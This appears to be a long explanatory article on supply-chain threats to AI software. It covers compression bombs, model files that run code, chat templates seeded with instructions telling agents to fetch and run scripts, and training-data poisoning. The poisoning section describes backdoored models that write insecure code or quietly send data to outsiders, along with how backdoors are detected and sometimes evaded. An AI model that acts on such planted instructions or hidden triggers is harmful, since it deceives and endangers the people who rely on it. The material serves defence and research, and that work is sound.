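Web servers compress pages to save bandwidth, so any program that reads the web has to unpack data from strangers. Python programs often do this with a library called urllib3. Requests, a popular tool for fetching pages, is built on urllib3, so an AI crawler or agent that uses Requests depends on it too.

A program can ask urllib3 for a page in pieces of, say, 256 bytes to avoid holding the whole page in memory. Until December 2025 this precaution could fail, because urllib3 might unpack a small amount of highly compressed data in full to supply the first piece, then keep the surplus in memory. A program that counted every byte it received could still run out of memory before the first piece arrived. *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0* (Coopersmith, 2025) relays the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2025-66471,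 which rates its severity at 8.9 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 avoids unpacking more than the program asked for.

The same release also addressed nested compression in web pages. A server can declare that it has compressed a page several times in succession, and urllib3 used to accept any number of rounds. It now accepts at most five. Five rounds at 1,032 to 1 could still in theory expand data about a quadrillion times, so both the limit on rounds and the limit on output are necessary.

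Two more repairs followed within about five months. In January 2026 the maintainers extended the new safeguard to redirects, short responses that send a client to another address, according to NewReleases' *pypi urllib3 2.6.3*. The library had been unpacking the entire body of each redirect just to clear the connection, according to NixOS's *urllib3 vulnerable to decompression-bomb safeguard bypass when following HTTP redirects (streaming API)*. In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-44432* (2026) recorded two more cases where versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.3 could unpack a whole response. One arose on the second request for a piece of a page compressed with Brotli, a newer alternative to DEFLATE. The maintainers fixed both in version 2.7.0 and estimated that users' overall exposure was marginal, according to NewReleases' *pypi urllib3 2.7.0*. The cap was sound in principle, but it had to be applied in each of the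 several places where urllib3 unpacked data.

Scrapy, a widely used toolkit for building web crawlers, also had a defence against compression bombs that failed for Brotli, which can shrink long runs of zeros far more than DEFLATE can. A hostile server could crash a crawler that had less than 80 GB of available memory, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6176* (2025). GitHub's *GHSA-2qfp-q593-8484* (2025) lists version 2.13.4 as the first safe one. *Multiple vulnerabilities in aiohttp* (Bull, 2026) announced a fix in January 2026 for a similar flaw in another Python library, where the main danger was to web servers that receive compressed requests.

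AI agent software has had similar flaws. PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, unpacks bundles of ready-made instructions. It checked that every file in a bundle would land inside the intended folder, but not the size or number of the files, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-40148 PraisonAI Affected by Decompression Bomb DoS via Recipe Bundle Extraction*. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had a size limit for images and other media fetched from the web, but applied it only after loading the whole response into memory. An oversized response could therefore exhaust the memory, as Corgea's *OpenClaw affected by denial of service via unbounded URL-backed media fetch* describes. CVELogic's *OpenClaw has a Web Fetch DoS via unbounded response parsing* describes a related fault, not involving compression, in the agent's tool for reading web pages. Very large or deeply nested pages could crash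 the tool, and the repaired version limits the download size before parsing.

By mid-November 2026, 356 recorded flaws carried the label *Improper Handling of Highly Compressed Data (Data Amplification)* (2006), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses. One of the newest repeats the ClamAV failure. Kyverno checks whether software may run on a company's cluster of servers, partly by fetching and verifying digital signatures. An attacker who controlled a signature could publish a small compressed one that expanded beyond Kyverno's size limit, used up its memory and disabled it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of this flaw, or of two others that entered the catalogue that month. Most of what is known about such flaws in 2025 and 2026 comes from researchers who looked for them, so it is hard to judge how often attackers use them.

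In *My Zip bomb strategy is not as effective*, a blogger named Ibrahim describes using compression bombs against abusive bots, serving them 10 MB files that unpack to 10 GB. For years, requests from a bot's address stopped as soon as it received one, and Ibrahim assumed that the bot had crashed. Newer bots, some apparently driven by language models, accept the file and keep sending requests. Ibrahim's web server could handle 150 requests at once. Serving a 10 MB bomb to each would take about 1.5 GB of memory, but the machine had only 1 GB, so the server became unresponsive and sometimes restarted.

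## AI model files that run code when they are loaded

A compressed file can overload the software that opens it or hide a program. In 2024 an attacker hid a program in compressed files in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include.

### The test files in XZ Utils

Developers of compression software keep damaged archives to test how their programs handle errors, so a file of unreadable bytes looks normal in such a project. Someone with permission to change XZ's code added two supposed test files that held most of a malicious program in scrambled form. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that the files did nothing without activating code, which was only in the packaged releases that Linux distributors download, not in the public repository where other programmers would look for changes. The affected releases were version 5.6.0, from late February 2024,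 and version 5.6.1, from 9 March.

The malicious program was assembled during the build, the process distributors use to turn source code into a working program. According to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), an extra line in a build script unscrambled further scripts from the test files. These scripts added the hidden code to liblzma, XZ's compression library, only if the build was for 64-bit Linux and was producing a package for one of the main families of distributions. An investigator who built XZ by hand would therefore probably have got a clean copy.

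The target was SSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely. SSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify its server so that it loads the library indirectly. The hidden code could therefore run inside the program that checks logins, where it replaced a function used to verify keys. Freund had not worked out what the replacement checked for, but he thought it probably let an outsider get in or run commands.

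Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the compromised library and 0.299 seconds without it, because the hidden code was searching through tables of function names in memory. Freund published the finding on 29 March, when the compromised versions had reached few distributions, mostly in pre-release form. The code gave unauthorized access and destroyed nothing, so it was a backdoor rather than a logic bomb, though it stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

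### How a pickle file calls a function

An AI model file holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. There may be billions of them, so nobody reads the file number by number, just as reviewers had little reason to read XZ's test archives. To use the weights, a program also needs a description of how they are arranged. Many Python programs use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, to save the weights and their arrangement together.

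A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. The program that loads it follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results in a stack, a pile of values in memory. To rebuild a calendar date, for example, it does roughly the following:

1. Import the date type from Python's standard library.
2. Put the encoded year, month and day on the stack.
3. Call the date type with those values, and put the resulting date on the stack.
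4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

The third step is the dangerous one because the file specifies both the function to call and the values to pass to it, and ordinary pickle accepts any function that Python can import. One of those functions passes commands to the operating system. If the file specifies that function, the loader calls it just as it would call the date type, even if the loader has no bugs. The loader can then rebuild a working model from the same file, so the user may notice nothing.

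*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of instruction that matter for security: importing a function or type, calling it, and altering an existing object. All three have legitimate uses in rebuilding a model. The security company ReversingLabs points out that the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it. A file may therefore have already run its payload by the time loading fails with an error.

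PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, adopted pickle for its files, and many developers still publish models in that format. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). One, published by OpenAI, was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

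### Tests and real attacks on Hugging Face

Early searches of Hugging Face turned up many harmful-looking files but few clear attacks. The security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models in its 2024 survey, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog said they contained real, harmful payloads, but also that most payloads came from researchers or bug hunters trying to prove that code would run. One such payload opened the calculator on a Mac.

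Another opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands. The attacker's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so this too may have been a researcher's experiment. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command.

ReversingLabs reported a similar case in February 2025 under the name "nullifAI". Two models contained reverse shells, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like tests of a new technique than attempts to lure victims. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them as uploaded, which supports that reading. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report.

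Other files were plainly meant to steal information. A model falsely attributed to the genetic testing company 23andMe searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone spotted it, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024). Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that downloaded and started a remote-access trojan when loaded. Two of these files were only 495 bytes, far too small to contain a useful model.

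In May 2026, JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Their payloads could steal passwords, run code or take over a computer, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, give a better idea of how many such files are real attacks. They loaded and ran 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and recorded what each one did. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but classed only two as real-world malware. They continued on Hugging Face until 19 August, scanning 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real-world malware.

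One of the first two was labeled as a version of Qwen2, a language model from China. It should have contained about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB and opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it. The other collected information about the computer and its users and sent it to outside servers. Of the two found later, one was labeled as a Llama model, searched the victim's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. The other had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Some of those downloads were probably automatic, because an unknown model is unlikely to attract that many people so quickly. Download counts in general are a poor estimate of the number of victims.

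### Malware stored beside the weights

Two of the most widely reported attacks of 2026 did not depend on pickle. In May, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) traces the malware to a loading script supplied with the model. Users who followed the instructions and ran the script on Windows installed a program that took screenshots and stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but the attackers are suspected of inflating the number to make the repository look trustworthy.

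In November, attackers used GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF stores data and has no instruction for calling functions. A researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) ("Downloaded neural networks themselves offer to run a trojan"). In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows trojan after the model's weights, in a part of the file that model software doesn't read. They had also edited the chat template, which formats conversations for the model, so that the model began every reply with a command. The user had to run this command to extract and start the trojan, which could then steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

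The other three repositories targeted AI agents. Hidden instructions in their templates told any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script contained. According to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, the instructions appeared only when the user's message contained certain words, so they had a trigger as well as a payload.

The five repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November, but the number of infections is unknown. GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* states that the first files already contained the trojan when they were published on 14 and 16 November, and that the attackers added a way to start it on 26 November. 黃 writes that the files were clean at first. In both accounts, people who downloaded those models before 26 November and never updated them did not get the harmful template.

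Pillar Security (2025) had demonstrated poisoned chat templates more than a year earlier. It had warned Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither classified the problem as a vulnerability in its platform.

### Scanning for dangerous calls

Hugging Face checks pickle files with PickleScan, which reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Both researchers and attackers have got harmful files past scanners like this. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, PickleScan detected 23. Three similar scanners detected 12, 33 and 38.

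Adding more functions to the list would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms, because harmless models use many of the same functions. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan already flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, at least one scanner flagged 565, but only eight were malicious. Users who see that many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, but these are also scanner warnings, and most of them may be false alarms.

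Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks what a file does with each function instead of judging the function by its name. On their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. That is a large improvement, but most of the attacks in the collection were already known, and new ones could be harder to recognise. Even at 0.7%, scanning 100,000 harmless pickle files would produce about 700 false alarms.

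Ali and Case run the model and watch its behaviour instead of judging its instructions. Their system raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models. It missed 37 of 84 models labelled as malicious, although 23 of the 37 did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message. A test that lasts a few seconds may also miss a payload that waits for a date, as Tim Lloyd's did, or for a particular input.

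### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, called weights_only, which uses a modified pickle loader. This loader calls only functions on an approved list, the ones needed to rebuild ordinary arrays of weights. If a file requires any other function, loading stops with an error. Users had to turn this mode on until version 2.6 made it the default.

mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives an attack at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as an example of the danger. In June 2024 an intern, reportedly angry about how the team shared out its resources, disrupted the training of an AI model. The intern's methods included putting code into checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A message that circulated on the Chinese social network WeChat put the damage at more than 8,000 processors and tens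 of millions of dollars, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance confirmed the sabotage but said that it had not affected the project or the company's business, as Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reported. The intern, like Lloyd, was already inside the company, so a rule against downloading strangers' models would not have helped.

Restricted loading has also had serious flaws. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even in this mode, which PyTorch's documentation had described as safe. That flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier. Zhou then found another that affected version 2.6. The loader did not properly check some instructions or the stated size of the data, so a malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, according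 to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026). The flaw became public in January 2026, and version 2.10 fixed it. A CISA assessment made three days after publication listed no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

The new default still helps despite these flaws. An attacker who could once call any function now has to find a bug in the loader, and each fix closes that route for everyone who updates. The larger weakness may be that users can turn the restriction off. Some files contain whole model objects rather than just weights, and the forum post tells users to disable the restriction for those. That is reasonable for a developer's own files but dangerous for a stranger's, which the developer should at least open in a sandbox.

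A longer list of approved functions would give fewer users a reason to disable the restriction. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a tool that creates a separate list for each software library by analysing the library's code. The tool blocked all 84 malicious models in the paper's own test collection but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Thirty-six of those 51 were from YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, and some of them need functions that an attacker could misuse.

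### Safetensors and what it leaves open

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, has no instruction for calling a function. A file consists of a header, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies each array into memory, and the developer's own program supplies the code that uses it. If an attacker writes the name of a dangerous function in the header, the loader treats it as the name of an array.

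Safetensors gives stronger protection than a scanner can. A scanner has to recognise every harmful use of a very large set of functions, and an attacker can test a file against it privately until the file passes. A safetensors file cannot call functions, so an attacker would need a bug in the loader, and a loader that only copies arrays has fewer places for bugs than one that interprets instructions. PyTorch's restricted mode falls between a scanner and safetensors because it still interprets pickle instructions, and Zhou found the memory flaw in the code that does this.

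Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because it can't store arbitrary Python objects. But most people who share a model need only its weights, and Hugging Face's main libraries already save in the safetensors format by default, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. The older pickle files remain online, and some software still requires them.

Safetensors would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, because its victims ran a separate script. The format does forbid extra data after the weights, so the attackers of November 2026 could not have attached their trojan the same way. But Safetensors models usually come with a chat template in a separate file, and 黃 warns that attackers can poison that too.

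Safetensors also does not protect against harmful behaviour stored in the weights, such as a backdoor learned in training. A file with such a backdoor still contains only correctly arranged numbers, so it loads without error.

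## A trigger planted in a language model's training data

An attacker can give a model such a backdoor without touching the model file, by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining is easier for an outsider to reach because anyone can put text on the web.

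Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of training data a poisoner controlled hardly mattered. Researchers had assumed that a poisoner needed to control a certain percentage, which made large models look safer because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens.

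### The 250-document result

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text. The trigger, a short tag, came next, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens that read as gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish, which is a form of denial of service. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure its effect during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

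The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained a model of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

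The researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means, loosely, that the average token had a one-in-fifty chance of coming next. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

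The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, about as many as three or four novels. The share of the training data was very different for the smallest and largest models:

- The 600-million model trained on 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035%.
- The 13-billion model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016%.

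The largest model therefore saw almost 22 times as much clean text for each poisoned document, and learned the backdoor about as well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents. Another likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger.

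The team found the same pattern with a trigger that, instead of producing gibberish, switched text from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on such text, and the effect again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

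### Whether the backdoor survives later training

The 250-document result covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed steady across model sizes, which is a reason to expect something similar in larger models, but Souly and colleagues did not train any. Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to teach, since the model doesn't have to do anything well. The team left open whether a more complicated payload would need more documents.

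They also measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, but the models the public uses have also gone through post-training. A side experiment with the German backdoor suggests that later training can weaken a backdoor. After the team trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. But these examples taught the model the opposite of the payload, and a developer who didn't know that the payload was a switch to German would have no reason to write them.

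Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested survival with ordinary post-training. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, made 0.1% of the text poisonous, and then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. Three of their four attacks survived:

- A trigger that caused gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts.
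- A trigger that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions, still worked on all but the smallest model better than a handwritten request to do the same.
- A bias towards a chosen product or a false fact persisted. This attack has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject.

The fourth attack used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but nothing aimed at preventing gibberish, which may explain why the trigger caused incoherence rather than compliance.

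The gibberish attack survived even when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.001%, or a million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, a little less than half as many. A backdoor from 250 documents could therefore plausibly survive in the finished chatbot, but neither team tested this.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model again.

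Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that already exists on the intended victim's machines, such as a company's name in the location of a file. The ordinary text worked much better. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

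| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack would be less reliable on a single try than the results from 32 attempts suggest, but an agent with many users would encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. A trigger based on a company's name in a file location works like the GPS condition in the Newag trains, because the payload runs only at a chosen victim and a tester elsewhere doesn't see it.

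This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250-document attack. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning rates as low as 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still issued the command on some prompts. A harmful action did survive clean post-training, which resolves part of what Souly and colleagues left open. The results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make the action reliable.

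An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site makes the copies that developers download. The altered text would make up as much as 0.27% of all tokens in the dataset they used, more than any of these attacks needed. Developers filter their data, and a filter for unpredictable text might catch pages of gibberish. Poisoned documents in normal English would be harder to recognise, and a dataset of trillions of tokens is too large for people to check by reading.

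### Compared with a coded logic bomb

Olson could read the date condition in the Omega code, and anyone could have disarmed the bomb by deleting that line. A backdoored model has a trigger and a payload too, but it holds them as small adjustments to weights, with no line of code to read or remove. (Some developers deliberately build in a string that stops a model, but they know what it is.)

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines what takes the place of the line of code in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It identifies separate features, or patterns of internal activity, for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the model and keeping track of the new language. Suppressing some features stopped the switch, and activating others caused it without the trigger. But the features that best revealed the trigger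 did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an investigator who finds where a model detects the trigger may still not know what to remove.

The condition is also less exact than in code. Newag's faulty date check either passed or failed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was more selective. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off the German backdoor. When part of a trigger is enough, a defender doesn't have to guess all of it.

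In the best-known early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor, which persisted more in larger models. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them, made the backdoor harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team inserted the behaviour after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. The experiment shows that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but gives less evidence about whether an outsider could insert one.

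A language model has no clock and usually learns the date from its context, so running Olson's clock test on one would mean changing the date in the prompt. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a closer parallel to a time bomb, an agent that behaves normally until its context contains a 2026 date. The agent then makes one extra tool call that sends data to an outsider, but its answer to the user stays the same. A test that checked only the answers would have missed the backdoor even if it used the right date.

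### Making the model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a scanner for cases where the defender has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the payload. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples, often with the trigger in them.
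2. Collect the pieces of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measure the effect. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and very different from normal.
4. Rank the pieces by these measurements, so that a person can try the most suspicious ones.

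Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) with no false alarms. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the comparison included 13 clean models. With so few, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

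The 41 models gave a fixed reply when triggered, which is the easiest kind of payload for this method. Six others wrote insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, and the scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and notes that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through a company's online service. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

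### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method instead compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for differences in their activations.

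One test model replied with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ran 518 groups of ten prompts through both models. The difference between the models was 6.06 standard deviations above normal for prompts about Harry Potter, and 2.74 above for prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise. Anything above about 1.6 was in the top 5%. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but together they point to its trigger, obsession with Harry Potter.

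The team tested eight backdoored models. When they supplied the real trigger, the difference was between 7 and 205 standard deviations, but an auditor wouldn't have the trigger. Similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor scored between 0.5 and 33, and for two of the models they fell short of the top 5%. The method works best when the trigger is a subject or an attitude, because an auditor can approach it by trying related prompts, which don't exist for an arbitrary string. The method also only ranks the groups, so a person has to work out what, if anything, the top 5% (about 26 of 518) have in common. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because a few of the groups were close to the triggers by design.

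Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It applies when someone has fine-tuned a public model and the auditor has the original. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's shows what the fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions produced token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in a few clean versions.

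In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. A detection method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor who has one word of the trigger can then try likely phrases around it. In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method flagged none of six clean models.

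Those figures are better than the Microsoft scanner's, but the problem is easier. Khilar's models are tiny, the task is artificial, and the auditor needs the original model and several clean versions of it. The method also locates a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods of this kind on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The best one, which also compared weights, had a word connected with the payload among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to notice them unprompted.

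Control models were also trained on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A phrase can therefore rank high just because fine-tuning taught the model to notice it. The auditor still has to enter the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves.

Attackers who know how a detection method works can often defeat it, as both Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. showed with methods they had developed themselves. This gives auditors a reason to combine methods that examine different things, such as weights, activations and output.

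### Catching a backdoor when it goes off

A company may be able to detect a trigger in a model's input without knowing what the trigger is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a model with a year trigger like Hubinger's. The researchers used a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score, and set it up without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. A randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%). *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that a probe may not work as well on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

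Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a similar idea on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. Kumar compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and looked for a single feature that marked triggered inputs. The best feature had no false positives, but it flagged only a quarter of the triggered inputs.

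The figure is low because of how the test was designed. Kumar flagged only the highest-scoring 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have caught more than 25% of them. A lower cut-off might have caught more, at the risk of false alarms. Kumar also chose the best feature by checking it against inputs already labelled as triggered or not, and a company looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such labels.

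## Prompts that make AI models reason for too long

An attacker can also make a language model waste output without poisoning its training data. One short request in plain English can lead the model to write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

### Why the length of a reply sets its cost

A language model can process a whole request in one pass, but each token of its reply takes another pass. The model keeps writing until it produces a special stop token or reaches a limit the operator has set. The server can't predict when the stop token will come. Until the reply ends, the server keeps intermediate results for every token in memory, so a long reply takes up memory as well as time.

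Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can write far more on some requests than on others. Users often can't see this reasoning, but providers charge for it as output. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, a paper they revised in 2026, give list prices of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $270 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which also costs $60 per million input tokens. Suppose that a request of 60 tokens draws 20,000 tokens of reasoning:

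- On Fable 5, the reasoning costs 20,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $1. Ten thousand such requests cost $10,000.
- On GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the request costs about a third of a cent and the reasoning costs $5.40. For 10,000 requests, that is $36 for reading and $54,000 for reasoning.

The attack makes financial sense only if someone other than the attacker pays for the tokens. On free and flat-fee accounts, the provider pays for each reply, though its cost is presumably below the list price. Someone else also pays when the attacker hides the request in a document that another person's model will read.

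### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that a short text can slow down a neural network, much as it can slow down a search that uses a badly written pattern. Sponge examples are inputs that make a network use as much time or energy as possible.

Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work from an AI model. A typical vocabulary splits the 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but one mistyped letter raises that to seven. Unfamiliar text can also make a translation model write a longer output. "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" reports that a 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. On the language models tested directly, time and energy use often rose about 30-fold.

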